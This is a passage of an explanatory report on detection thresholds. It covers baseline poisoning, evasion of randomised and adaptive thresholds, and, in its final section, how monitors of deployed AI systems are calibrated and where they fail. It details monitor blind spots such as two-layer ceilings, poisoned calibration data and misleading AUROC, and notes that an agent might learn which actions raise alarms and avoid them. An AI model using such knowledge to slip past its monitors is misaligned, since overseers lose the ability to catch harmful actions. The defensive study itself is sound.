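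Concavity therefore gives the defender no reason to randomise against an attacker who knows the current draw. Randomising does help if the draw is hidden and detection ends the attack without any harm, as in the last row of the table. Aiming for the high threshold then gives the attacker an impact of 4.29 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 2.15 on average. The attacker does better by staying below the low threshold, for an impact of 3.03, which is 7% lower than under a fixed threshold with equally frequent false alarms. The defender can improve on this by drawing the low threshold just often enough to deter the attacker from aiming for the high one, which is 29% of the time. False alarms then come once in 333 steps, and the impact is 11% lower than under a fixed threshold with that rate.

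### Free retries

All of these games give the attacker one attempt. Suppose instead that an attacker needs to succeed only once, such as by getting one malicious file past a filter, and that the filter draws a new threshold for every upload. With the 40% mixture, an attack at intensity 8 passes 60% of the time. If failed attempts have no consequences, the attacker can resubmit the same file until it passes, which happens within three attempts 94% of the time and within five 99% of the time. The low threshold then still causes false alarms but prevents almost none of these attacks.

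A penalty helps, but it has to be larger than in the one-attempt game. An attacker who keeps trying at 8 fails twice for every three successes, so a penalty of 2 per failure averages 1.33 per success. This leaves a net gain of 6.67, compared with 4 from the safe attack. To deter this attacker, the defender would have to use the low threshold two thirds of the time, which raises false alarms in the example from 460 to 700 a day. If retries carry no penalty, the defender can deter the attacker only by always using 4.

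The same weakness affects any detector that can give different verdicts on the same input, even if the randomness is unintentional. An attacker can keep resubmitting an input to try to get a favourable verdict.

The defender can make the draw depend on a secret key and on the event, so that an identical event always gets the same threshold. The attacker then has to change the event to get a new draw. If the key is applied to a file's exact contents, a trivial edit is enough, so the defender should apply it to features that are hard to change, such as the account or the type of activity. (A later section covers keyed AI monitors.) The defender can also use a stateful detector that counts failed attempts, which makes later attempts riskier than the first.

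Attackers can also use retries to learn the probabilities. Ten probes can find a fixed threshold among 1,024 possible values, but a single probe of a randomised threshold reveals only the verdict for that day or event. To estimate a 40% chance of an alarm to within 5 percentage points, an attacker needs about 370 probes, each with an independently drawn threshold. Learning the probabilities defeats a mixture that works only while they are secret, but not one that the defender chose on the assumption that attackers know them.

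### Attackers with nothing to lose

In the password example, the attacker is deterred by both the lost reward and the penalty. If the penalty is zero but the attacker gets only one attempt, an attack at 8 earns 8(1 − q), and the defender has to draw 4 on half of days to deter it. This raises 550 false alarms a day, about 20% more than with a penalty of 2. With a penalty of 20, the defender would need to draw 4 on only 14% of days, which would raise about 230 false alarms a day.

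A randomised threshold does not deter an attacker who also keeps the reward after an alarm. Someone who steals a database in one burst, for example, does not care if the alarm sounds afterwards. Randomising the threshold may still help investigators, since an alarm will sometimes reveal a theft that a fixed threshold would have missed. To stop such a theft, the defender needs a faster response or a hard limit on how much data one account can take.

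### When a fixed classifier does just as well

Some attackers can lower their chance of detection without giving up any reward. For example, a spammer with twenty wordings that sell equally well will choose the one least likely to be flagged.

Suppose the defender produces these chances as Roussillon and Loiseau describe, by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and flagging every message whose chance is at least that large. Each number drawn gives an ordinary fixed classifier. The spammer's best choice against every one of these classifiers is the wording with the lowest chance, so knowing the draw would not help. The defender's expected loss when randomising is therefore the average of the fixed classifiers' losses. At least one fixed classifier must have a loss no greater than that average, and the defender can use it every day without keeping anything secret.

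This argument covers any number of spammers, each with their own set of wordings. It fails in the password game because the attacker there would attack at 8 on lenient days and at 4 on strict ones if they knew the draw. Randomising can reduce the defender's total cost only when hiding the draw forces the attacker to give something up. (A defender with an exact quota of false alarms may still need to mix two classifiers to meet it.)

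A defender should first consider what an attacker has to give up to get a lower score. An attacker who guesses passwords more slowly or steals smaller sums gains less from the attack. But an attacker who rephrases a message often loses little, and in that case a better fixed classifier may help more than a random one.

### Drawing per event, per account or per period

How often the defender redraws the threshold affects both the attacker's chances of evading detection and the honest users. Suppose an attacker repeatedly sends events at intensity 8 through one account, and the threshold is 4 on 40% of draws. In the table, a period covers ten of these events.

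| New draw for each | No alarm after 1 event | After 10 events | After 30 events | How the attacker gets another draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 60% | 0.6% | Almost 0% | Tries again |
| Account | 60% | 60% | 60% | Opens another account |
| Period | 60% | 60% | 22% | Waits |

Drawing a new threshold for each event works best against long attacks that end at the first alarm, for instance because the defender closes an account tied to a verified identity. It is the worst choice when the attacker can retry without penalty and needs to succeed only once.

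If the threshold is drawn once per account, an attacker who is caught needs a new account to try again. But an account that survives its first event at 8 has the high threshold and can continue at 8 forever. In a long attack, the penalty for being caught becomes negligible compared with the rewards, and the defender has to draw the low threshold of 4 half the time instead of 40% of the time. An attacker with many accounts can test them all and keep the roughly three in five that have the high threshold. This method is also hard on honest users. If everyone behaves alike, the 40% of users with the low threshold get 87% of the false alarms, month after month, and the defender can't give them a reason.

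Drawing one threshold per period treats all users alike, but one attacker can probe for the current threshold and tell the others. False alarms also swing between 1,000 on some days and 100 on others, so a team staffed for the average of 460 will fall behind whenever the threshold drawn is 4. Umsonst and colleagues expect operators of a large plant to rarely switch thresholds because reconfiguring the system is costly. They suggest that a factory that works in batches could draw a new threshold for each batch.

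A defender can also combine the last two methods by giving each account its own threshold and redrawing it every month. The workload then stays steady, no user has the low threshold permanently, and probing one account reveals nothing about the others' thresholds. An attacker who plans to use an account for two months earns 8 in total by staying at 4. Attacking at 8 each month earns only 6.4 on average, because an alarm in the first month also prevents the second attack. This extra deterrence depends on accounts being hard to replace. If the attacker can immediately buy a new account for the penalty of 2, an alarm no longer prevents the next month's attack, and the two strategies earn the same on average.

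## Do adaptive thresholds help, or can the attacker move them?

Unlike the thresholds in the last section, which changed at random, an adaptive threshold changes with factors such as the time of day, the person being monitored or the latest data. Engineers can set a timetable of thresholds in advance, which an attacker can't move. They can also fit a baseline to each person or machine, or keep relearning what is normal from recent events, but an attacker who supplies enough of the data can move these baselines.

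### Scheduling thresholds by possible harm

An attack on a water network does more damage when demand is high. A fixed threshold strict enough for the busiest hours causes needless false alarms at night. Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, let the threshold change from hour to hour. (Some of them later worked on the separate thresholds for each sensor described earlier.)

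In their model, a lower threshold detects an attack sooner but raises more false alarms. The attacker knows the whole schedule, chooses when to start, and continues until the alarm sounds. The defender tries to minimise the sum of three costs:

cost of changing thresholds + cost of investigating false alarms + damage done before detection.

Each threshold has a detection delay. The alarm sounds at the first hour when the attack has lasted at least as long as the delay for that hour's threshold. Lowering the threshold in the morning shortens the delay, so it can expose an attack that began overnight.

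The algorithm finds the best schedule as follows:

1. List the damage that an attack could do over every possible stretch of the day.
2. For each amount P on the list, find the cheapest schedule that allows no attack to do more than P. The algorithm works backwards from the last hour, keeping track of how long an undetected attack may have been running and what the previous threshold was.
3. Add P to the cost of each schedule and choose the one with the lowest total.

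The running time grows at most with the sixth power of the number of time steps. This is manageable for 24 hourly steps, but switching from hours to minutes could multiply the running time by up to 47 billion.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the method on one day's water demand, assuming that hourly damage is proportional to demand. The table shows the results when each false alarm counts as 8 units of loss and each threshold change counts as 10.

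| | Fixed threshold | Scheduled thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | 6 hours | 23 hours until late morning, 1 hour around midday, 3 hours for most of the rest |
| Damage from the worst attack | 99 | 39 |
| False alarms and threshold changes | 82.9 | 99.9 |
| Total loss | 181.9 | 138.9 |

The schedule reduces the total loss by 24%. The whole saving comes from reduced damage, since the defender's other costs rise by 17 units. If changing the threshold costs 45 units or more, the best schedule is a fixed threshold.

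These figures come from a detector that few operators would tolerate. The fixed threshold's false-alarm cost of 82.9 units means about ten false alarms a day in only 24 decisions. The model also assumes that every attack sets off the alarm after a known delay, but the zero-residual attack described earlier never makes a CUSUM detector's sum rise, so no schedule of thresholds would catch it.

The attacker can't change a threshold schedule that engineers base on past demand. But if software sets the threshold from live demand readings, an attacker who can falsify those readings can make a busy hour look quiet.

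### A separate baseline for each person

Professional cycling has tried both a common limit and individual ones. In 1997, its governing body began barring riders from racing for two weeks if their haematocrit, the share of blood volume made up of red cells, was above 50%. The drug EPO raises haematocrit by making the body produce more red cells, which carry oxygen. A rider with a small centrifuge could measure their own haematocrit and dope up to the limit.

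Suppose natural haematocrit averages 45 across riders with a standard deviation of 3, and one rider's readings vary from test to test with a standard deviation of 1.5. A rider whose natural level is 42 can add 8 points before reaching the limit of 50. A clean rider with a natural level of 49 will fail a quarter of their tests.

The athlete biological passport, which cycling introduced in 2008, compares each blood test with the same athlete's earlier tests. Its software starts with a range for the whole population and narrows it as the athlete's results come in. The main measures are the concentration of haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen) and a score that combines that concentration with the share of young red cells. Experts review a suspicious profile before the authorities bring a case.

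The same method applied to the haematocrit example gives the limits below, which are three standard deviations above the level the software predicts. Both riders have a natural level of 42, but one had already reached 46 by doping before the first test.

| Earlier tests | Limit for the clean rider | Limit for the rider who doped from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| 1 | 48.6 | 51.8 |
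| 5 | 47.1 | 50.9 |
| 10 | 46.8 | 50.7 |

After ten tests, the clean rider could add less than 5 points, compared with 8 under the common limit. The rider who doped from the start could reach 8.7 points above their natural level, more than the common limit allowed. How well an individual baseline works therefore depends on the quality of the data from its first few tests.

Small doses can go undetected even when the baseline is clean. In 2011, Michael Ashenden and colleagues gave ten volunteers small injections of EPO twice a week for up to twelve weeks. Their total haemoglobin rose by 10%, about as much as after a transfusion of two bags of blood. The passport software flagged none of them while they were receiving the drug. The passport measures concentrations, which also depend on how much fluid the blood contains, so it may not fully reflect an increase in the total.

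Because there were only ten volunteers, the true detection rate could be as high as about 26%. The result still shows that a substantial gain can fit within individual limits.

The World Anti-Doping Agency extended the passport to steroids in 2014 and to growth hormone in 2023. Neither addition makes the blood measurements more sensitive to small doses of EPO. Testers can also use a slightly unusual profile to decide whom to test directly for EPO, since ordering a test requires weaker evidence than accusing an athlete.

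### Leading a baseline that keeps learning

A thief with a stolen card gives up money by making a smaller purchase to stay below the threshold. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* (Bhargava, 2019) describes how the thief could instead use baseline poisoning, which means sending harmless-looking data until the detector accepts a large purchase as normal.

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how much data such an attack needs. Their detector describes each event as a list of numbers and averages n past events to find a centre. It raises an alarm if a new event is further than r from the centre. Otherwise, it accepts the event and includes it in the average. They keep r fixed, partly because learning it from data would give the attacker something else to poison.

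The attacker wants the detector to accept a target event that is now far outside this distance. The fastest method is to send events that each lie just within r of the current centre, in the direction of the target. Every accepted event pulls the centre towards the target, so the attacker can place the next event a little further out.

If the detector averages all past data, each new event counts for less than the one before. The first moves the centre by about r/n, but after i attack events each one moves it by only about r/(n + i). These steps add up to at most

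r × ln(1 + i/n).

If the detector instead keeps a fixed window of n events and each new event replaces an average one, every attack event moves the centre by r/n, so i attack events move it by r × i/n. The table shows how many accepted events the attacker needs when n is 1,000.

| Distance to move the centre | Averaging all past data | Window of 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18r | 197 | 180 |
| 1r | 1,718 | 1,000 |
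| 2r | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5r | about 147,000 | 5,000 |
| 10r | about 22 million | 10,000 |

If a detector keeps all past data, an attacker needs an extremely large number of events to move its threshold far, but the detector also adapts very slowly to legitimate change. Once it has averaged a million events, it needs another nine million to move 90% of the way to a new normal level. With a window of 1,000 events, it needs only about 2,300, but an attacker can also move the threshold more easily.

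The first row matters most for the web attacks that Kloft and Laskov tested. They used real requests recorded at a German research institute and 20 types of attack on web servers. The attack requests lay only 0.06r to 0.18r outside the region the detector accepted. At that distance, the attacker needs at most 10% more events against a detector that remembers everything than against one with a window.

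Changing which event the window drops doesn't help much either. Dropping the oldest event, or one chosen at random, gives the attacker roughly the same progress as replacing an average one. When the window dropped the event most similar to the new one, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack events, although Kloft and Laskov had expected this rule to work better because it keeps the remaining data varied. When events had as many features as the window had events, the attack worked even faster than against the simple average. On the real web traffic, replacing between 2% and 35% of a 250-event window was enough to get an attack accepted.

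### When the attacker controls only part of the data

These counts assume that all the new data comes from the attacker. Honest events normally arrive as well and pull the centre back. If a share ν of the events comes from the attacker and honest behaviour hasn't changed, the two pulls balance when the centre has moved by

r × ν/(1 − ν).

An attacker who supplies 5% of the events can therefore move the centre by about 0.05r on average, and one who supplies 20% can move it by 0.25r. To move it by 5r this way, an attacker must supply five sixths of all events, no matter how long the attack lasts.

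By this formula, the web attacks needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. Simulations came close to these predictions. The attack that needed the largest share succeeded with 16% of the traffic but failed with 14%, and the one that needed the smallest succeeded with 6% but failed with 4.5%. Five percent of the traffic is a lot to generate on a busy site, but on a quiet one it may be only a few requests an hour.

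The formula also assumes that the detector accepts every honest event. In practice, as the centre moves towards the attacker's target, honest events on the far side start to set off alarms. The detector discards those events, so they no longer pull the centre back and the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose a cap on the false positive rate. If the rate exceeds α, the defender stops learning and restores an earlier, safe baseline. The centre can then move on average by at most

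r × (ν + α(1 − ν)) ÷ ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

If the attacker supplies 5% of the events and the cap is 0.5%, this is 0.058r, only slightly more than the 0.053r for a detector that accepts all honest events. In the tests, that cap was high enough not to interrupt normal operation.

A cap like this relies on false alarms from honest users, so it works for a baseline shared by many people. A baseline fitted to one account may have no honest users. An attacker who owns the account controls all of its data, so ν is 100% and there is no limit on how far the centre can move. The rider who doped from the start also controlled all the data behind the baseline.

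Individual baselines therefore leave less room for abuse when the early data is legitimate and the attacker arrives later, as with a stolen card. But an attacker who owns the account from the beginning can shift the baseline much more easily, because no one else's behaviour counteracts the change.

### Gradual poisoning and robust statistics

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies poisoning of a detector for large computer networks. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that explain most of the variation in traffic across the network's links. It raises an alarm if the residual, the part of the traffic that these patterns don't explain, is too large.

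The attacker adds junk traffic along the route of a planned attack. When the defender retrains the detector, the variation on that route becomes part of a normal pattern. The real attack then leaves a smaller residual and may raise no alarm. Keeping more patterns does not prevent this.

Adding all the junk at once might raise an alarm. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* also covers the Boiling Frog attack, in which the attacker adds a little more junk in each training period, so that every retrained detector accepts slightly more than the last. If the defender retrains weekly and the attacker can raise the accepted amount by 10% each time, that amount doubles in just over seven weeks and grows 142-fold in a year.

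PCA is vulnerable because it measures variation with squared deviations, which give extreme values great weight. Rubinstein and colleagues replaced it with a version that uses the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the values from their median. If an attacker replaces 5% of normally distributed readings with readings 20 standard deviations above the average, the standard deviation becomes about 4.5 times as large, while the median absolute deviation rises by only about 6%. Their version resisted poisoning and had a much lower false positive rate than the original when both learned from poisoned data.

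Robust methods can have drawbacks when there is no attack. *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh, 2022) tests them on electricity readings from 200 homes. The detector learns an upper and a lower threshold from two years of data. The simulated attacker made some of the meters report too little electricity for three months of that period. This widened both thresholds, although the false readings were all too low. The poisoned months lowered the expected level for that season, so the honest readings from the other year looked unusually high and pushed up the upper threshold.

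Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed the loss function, the formula that determines how strongly each past reading influences the threshold. With the usual squared loss, a reading ten times as far from the threshold has ten times the influence. With the Huber loss, influence stops growing beyond a set distance, and with the Cauchy loss it shrinks. At ten times that distance, a reading under the Cauchy loss has about a tenth of the influence it would have under the Huber loss and a hundredth of its influence under the squared loss.

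The Cauchy loss allowed the least undetected damage, or tied for the least, in their comparisons. But without any poisoning, it reduced the mean time between false alarms from 364 days to 45.5. Some of the extreme readings it discounts are legitimate, and a threshold that largely ignores them will raise an alarm when similar readings return. One false alarm every six or seven weeks may be acceptable for a neighbourhood of 200 homes, but an eightfold increase would be much harder to accept on the login server, which already raises 1,000 false alarms a day.

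Robust statistics also give less protection when the poisoned data isn't extreme. In the attack Kloft and Laskov analyse, every event lies within the range the detector already accepts. A median limits how far each event can shift the centre, but a patient attacker with a large enough share of the data can still move it.

### Slower learning, frozen baselines and review

The simplest remedy is to make the detector learn more slowly. Increasing its window from 1,000 events to 10,000 forces the attacker to send ten times as many events, but the detector also takes ten times as long to adapt to legitimate changes. This is worthwhile if normal behaviour changes slowly and attackers either have to pay for their events or need results quickly. It does little against an attacker who can generate events for free.

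A frozen reference baseline gives a firmer limit. Suppose the defender keeps a copy of the original centre and stops learning once the current centre is 0.5r away from it. The detector then never accepts an event more than 1.5r from the original centre, however many events the attacker sends. If honest behaviour moves further than that, someone has to decide whether to approve a new reference. An attacker who makes a gradual attack look like honest change may gain another 0.5r with each approval.

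The defender can also review new data before the detector learns from it. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding the data back, for 24 hours for instance, until there is enough to estimate the false positive rate reliably. Checking events individually is less useful, because each poisoned event lies within the accepted range. Some defenders train several small models on different parts of the data and discard any event that at least one model flags as abnormal. But Kloft and Laskov point out that an attacker who knows these models can send events that all of them accept.

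The average of a whole batch reveals more. Suppose honest events vary in the attacker's chosen direction with a standard deviation of r/3. The average of 1,000 such events has a standard deviation of about 0.01r. An attacker who supplies 5% of the batch shifts that average by about 0.05r, or nearly five standard deviations. The reviewer would easily see the shift if they knew which direction to check. With thousands of directions to check, they would need a stricter test to avoid false alarms.

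The reviewer also can't tell from the test why the average moved, because a new product or a change in season could have the same effect as an attacker. Bhargava tried to detect poisoning from the shift it causes in three other kinds of detector, and found that this was possible but made the detectors perform worse.

A defender who uses individual baselines can also keep a common limit and apply whichever is lower. In the haematocrit example, the rider who doped from the start has an individual limit of 50.7 after ten tests, but the common limit still holds them to 50. The clean rider's limit remains 46.8. A clean rider with a natural level of 49 would still fail a quarter of all tests under the common limit, so the defender may have to raise that limit or allow documented exceptions.

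## How are thresholds set in the monitoring of deployed AI systems, and what do they guarantee?

An AI monitor is a classifier or language model that scores the inputs, outputs or actions of a deployed AI system for misuse or unauthorised behaviour. The defender usually sets its threshold by running the monitor on past harmless sessions and choosing a score that few of them exceed. This limits false alarms to a chosen rate but does not limit how many attacks the monitor misses.

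### What a monitor scores and what follows an alarm

A monitor can score a user's prompt before the model answers, the answer as the model writes it, a single action, or a whole session. Actions matter most for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a database search or an email program. Scoring a prompt lets the defender act before any harm occurs, but a prompt often contains little evidence. A whole session contains much more, but by the time it ends the agent may already have done harm, such as deleting files.

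After an alarm, the defender can block the answer, stop the agent, send the session to a stronger model or a person for review, or suspend the account. The right threshold depends on the response. A service that gets 1,000 false alarms a day, like the login server, can have a second model recheck them with little extra computation, but few services could accept suspending 1,000 innocent customers a day. A defender can therefore set several thresholds on one score, with a low one for rechecking and a high one for suspension.

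Both users and AI agents might adapt to a monitor. Snowflake, a data software company that monitors AI agents used by its own staff, distinguishes people who direct an agent towards something harmful from agents that exceed or misread a legitimate task. A user with harmful aims can rephrase a request or open another account. An agent that could predict which actions raise alarms might avoid them, though one that only misreads its task isn't hiding anything. The experiments below mostly test harmful inputs, so they are weaker evidence about agents that evade monitoring than about users who do.

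### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a commercial monitor that scores whole agent sessions from their logs, in up to three layers:

1. Fast statistical models scan the traffic and pick out unusual sessions.
2. A language model reads those sessions and gives a verdict with an explanation.
3. If a case needs a closer look, a further analysis examines individual tool calls and their parameters.

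Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* says the product is in private preview and gives an example of how it works. A user asks a stock-keeping agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. No single call breaks a rule. The first layer flags the session because of the number and repetition of the calls, and the second classifies the activity as systematic copying of the catalogue. The resulting report gives a severity of "critical" and a probability of 95%, and recommends limiting or blocking that user's access to the tool.

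The analysis runs outside the live session, so it causes no delay but can't stop the action it is scoring. Customers can write code that compares the severity and probability with their own thresholds, then blocks later tool calls or halts a later turn.

A two-layer system catches an attack only if both layers flag it. Suppose the first layer flags 2% of harmless sessions and 80% of attacks, and the second flags 5% of those harmless sessions and 90% of those attacks. The overall false positive rate is 0.1%, and the system catches 72% of attacks. A customer who lowers the threshold on the final score can raise the share of attacks caught to 80% at most, because the language model in the second layer never processes sessions the first layer didn't flag.

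The customer also has to interpret the score, which Google Cloud defines as the likelihood, from 0 to 1, that a session contains a true anomaly. A customer who halts every session scoring above 0.9 still doesn't know how many harmless sessions that will halt. To find out, they need to test the threshold on their own harmless sessions.

### Choosing a threshold from harmless sessions

Setting a threshold in this way is called calibration. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a method called conformal risk control. To hold the false positive rate at 0.1%, a defender with 9,999 harmless sessions would apply it as follows:

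1. Run the monitor on all 9,999 sessions, none of which it learned from.
2. If it scores each step of a session separately, keep only the session's highest score, because one step above the threshold is enough to raise an alarm.
3. Sort the 9,999 scores from highest to lowest.
4. Multiply the target rate by the number of sessions plus one: 0.001 × 10,000 = 10.
5. Set the threshold at the tenth-highest score, and raise an alarm when a new session scores above it.

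The next harmless session brings the total to 10,000. If it is no different in kind from the others, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It raises an alarm only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%, and possibly less if some scores are tied.

A defender can easily make the mistake of calibrating the threshold on single steps instead of whole sessions. If each step then has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a session of 100 steps has up to a 10% chance of at least one.

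The 0.1% is an average over all the sets of 9,999 sessions the defender might have collected. Any particular set gives a threshold that is somewhat too high or too low, and the true rate exceeds 0.1% almost half the time. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version, which keeps the rate under the target with a chosen confidence. The table compares the two versions for a target of 0.1%, assuming the sessions are independent.

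| Harmless sessions | Threshold for 0.1% on average | True rate, nine times out of ten | Threshold for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | Highest score | 0.005% to 0.30% | Not enough data |
| 9,999 | 10th-highest | 0.05% to 0.16% | 5th-highest |
| 99,999 | 100th-highest | 0.08% to 0.12% | 84th-highest |

With fewer than 999 harmless sessions, a defender can't promise 0.1% even on average. The stricter version needs about 3,000.

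### What calibration assumes

The argument depends on the next harmless session being like the ones used for calibration. This fails when a company launches a product, gains a new kind of customer or updates the model. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector that learns only from safe text and scores how far a language model's internal activity departs from what it learned. With the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar safe text, the detector was tried on two kinds of harmless text it hadn't learned from, and flagged between 12% and 92% of it across six language models. Adjusting the scores with a small labelled sample, which included some of the new text, reduced this to 4.1% or less.

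Even when nothing changes, the promised false-alarm rate is an average over all sessions, so some users may get far more false alarms than others. For one model, Chen and colleagues grouped safe texts by similarity. The threshold that flagged 5% of the texts overall flagged none in 71 of the 98 groups and more than half in 7 others. A company could meet its target while blocking most of the work of a small group of customers, such as security researchers.

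Calibration also requires sessions that are actually harmless. Suppose 100 of the 9,999 sessions are attacks that nobody noticed, and all of them score higher than every harmless session. The tenth-highest score is an attack's score, so the monitor will catch only about one in ten further attacks of the same kind. With correct labels, it would have caught them all. An attacker who can get sessions into the calibration data can cause this deliberately, as in the baseline poisoning described earlier.

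### Why a limit on false alarms doesn't limit missed attacks

The calibration used only harmless sessions. A monitor that gave each session a random score would pass the same procedure, with exactly the guaranteed 0.1% false alarm rate, but would catch only 0.1% of attacks. Chen and colleagues also conclude from their mathematical analysis that controlling false positives does not by itself limit the share of unsafe inputs that a detector misses.

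The main guarantee in the work of Schirmer and colleagues covers false alarms. It still holds when an attacker knows the threshold, because the attacker's behaviour doesn't affect how harmless users score. It can fail if the attacker can tamper with the calibration data. Even when it holds, the guarantee doesn't help the defender catch the attacker.

Schirmer and colleagues also give a version that limits missed detections, the guarantee a defender would most want. A defender with 99 known attacks who wants to miss at most 10% would set the threshold at the tenth-lowest of the attacks' scores and raise an alarm at or above it. This does not limit the false positive rate. The guarantee holds only if the next attack resembles the 99, and an attacker who adapts to the monitor breaks that assumption.

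### A good ranking can go with poor detection

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by the area under its ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) summarizes a detector's performance across every possible threshold, including many that no defender would use. Suppose 10% of harmless sessions score higher than every attack, and the rest score lower than every attack. The detector has a high AUROC of 0.9, but it catches no attacks at any threshold with a false positive rate below 10%.

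Real detectors come close to this. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested four methods of detecting prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions for an AI agent in text the agent will read. Two were purpose-built detectors, and the other two asked a general language model to judge the text. The table shows the results on one of the test sets.

| Method | AUROC | Attacks caught at 1% false positives | False positives at the 0.5 threshold | Attacks caught at the 0.5 threshold |
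|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.82 | 0.5% | 20.0% | 58.6% |
| PIGuard | 0.83 | 2.1% | 20.0% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.90 | 57.4% | 6.7% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 0.93 | 55.3% | 11.8% | 87.0% |

At a 1% false positive rate, the first detector did no better than random guessing, which would catch 1% of attacks. The two judges caught more than half of the attacks, although their AUROCs were only slightly higher than the detectors'. The Llama judge's catch rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 27% to 75%.

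One cause of false alarms is harmless text that resembles an attack, such as a question about computer security. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) attributes the excess false alarms on such text to the scores it receives, rather than to a badly chosen threshold. To check this, the researchers used the correct answers to pick the best possible threshold, which no real defender could do. One detector still flagged at least 15.5% of the difficult harmless inputs at any threshold where it caught at least half of the attacks. A second detector could be limited to flagging 5% of those inputs, but it then caught at most 78.9% of attacks.

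*Beyond AUROC* (2026) looked for the same problem in detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. It tested 16 combinations of a detector and a language model, with thresholds meant to give 5% false positives. In 11 of them, the detector caught less than 20% of at least one large family of attacks, despite an AUROC of 0.85 or more on that family. An attacker who knows the threshold needs only one family of attacks that evades the detector, and an average over all attacks can hide such a family.

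These tests used fixed collections of attacks. Chen and colleagues also tested their detector on inputs that had been adapted to get harmful answers from the protected model. On ordinary tests with one model, the detector had an AUROC of 0.937 and caught 46% of unsafe inputs at a 5% false positive rate. At its deployment threshold, it flagged none of the 50 adapted inputs on that model and none of the 50 on a second model. With zero detections in 50 attempts, the true detection rate for such inputs is unlikely to be above about 6%.

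The AUROC, like the ROC curve it summarises, is limited because it describes a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker can change an input until it scores below the threshold. Nobody had adapted the 50 inputs to the detector, so Chen and colleagues expect an attacker who did so to be at least as successful. They claim only that their detector can find new kinds of unsafe input that were written without adapting to the defence, not that it withstands attackers who adapt.

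### One calibrated threshold against more complex tests

Schirmer and colleagues tested whether AI monitors benefit from accumulating evidence, as detectors in industrial control do. They compared a single calibrated threshold with two sequential tests, which learn how scores are distributed at each step and add up the evidence over a session. All the monitors used the same scores and calibration data.

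One experiment tested how well the methods detected wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The other tested how well they detected harmful content, both in single answers and in conversations where people had tried to provoke a model. The simple threshold kept false alarms within the target throughout, while one of the sequential tests exceeded it in two settings. The simple threshold caught more harmful content in the single answers, but a sequential test caught more in the conversations. In both experiments, the simple threshold raised its correct alarms earlier. In the mathematics experiment, it raised them about halfway through a wrong solution. Schirmer and colleagues conclude that the simple threshold is competitive with the more complex methods.

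The quality of the scores made a bigger difference. A scoring model trained for the task caught nearly all the harmful content in the single answers, while a general-purpose safety classifier caught less than 80% in the conversations. The experiments on mathematics problems also included a score that needs no separate scoring model, the model's own confidence in each word. With false alarms at about 30%, it caught around half of the wrong solutions, compared with over 90% for a separate scoring model.

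This result conflicts less with the earlier ones on CUSUM than it appears to. The safety classifier reads the whole conversation up to the current turn, so each score already reflects what came before, whereas a residual in a water plant describes one moment. These datasets also contained nobody trying to stay below the monitor's threshold, and in the earlier results memory helped most against such attackers. Schirmer and colleagues name adversarial robustness as a limit of their method, because the monitor inherits any weakness of the scores. Some of their false alarm targets also ranged from 5% to 50%, which would produce far more alarms than a service with a million sessions a day could review.

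### Watching for gradual change

A threshold calibrated in January may no longer suit the users of June. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, propose a way to notice when a deployed model's error rate has risen too far. A defender could apply it to an AI monitor's own errors. The method compares two estimates:

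1. Before deployment, calculate an upper bound on the normal error rate.
2. After each round of new data, calculate a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment.
3. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a set tolerance.

The defender can choose a limit, such as 5%, on the chance that the method ever raises a false alarm, however long it runs and however the data change. This guarantee covers only false alarms and does not limit how long a real deterioration can last before the alarm sounds.

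The method needs a small number of correct labels in every round. Suppose people review 100 sessions, and a language model labels those and 10,000 others. Measured with the language model's labels, the monitor's error rate is 3% on the 10,000 sessions and 4% on the 100. Measured with the reviewers' labels, it is 5% on the 100. The language model's labels therefore understate the error rate by about one percentage point, and adding that to the 3% gives a corrected estimate of 4%. Zhang and colleagues report that the method detected harmful shifts sooner and more accurately than earlier methods in experiments that included the monitoring of language models.

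The reviewed sessions have to be a random sample of all sessions, because reviewers who see only flagged sessions will find false alarms but never a missed attack. If attacks are rare, a random sample of 100 sessions will usually contain none.

Averaging over the whole period since deployment also makes the method slow to detect late changes. Suppose the normal error rate is 2% and the tolerance is one percentage point. If the rate jumps to 5% after 10 days, the average passes 3% on the sixth day after the jump, but if it jumps after 100 days, the average takes until the 51st day. If the rate instead starts at 2% and rises by 0.01 points a day, it reaches 4% before the average passes 3%, on day 200. These delays assume perfect estimates, and uncertainty makes them longer. The tolerance is also a threshold, so an attacker whose successes keep the average error rate within it will not set off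 this alarm.

### What review costs

Both calibration and this kind of checking depend on people who can tell harmful sessions from harmless ones. Snowflake published figures on how much of that work leads to anything. Its staff reviewed 610 sessions that its detector had flagged in internal data:

| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |
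| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
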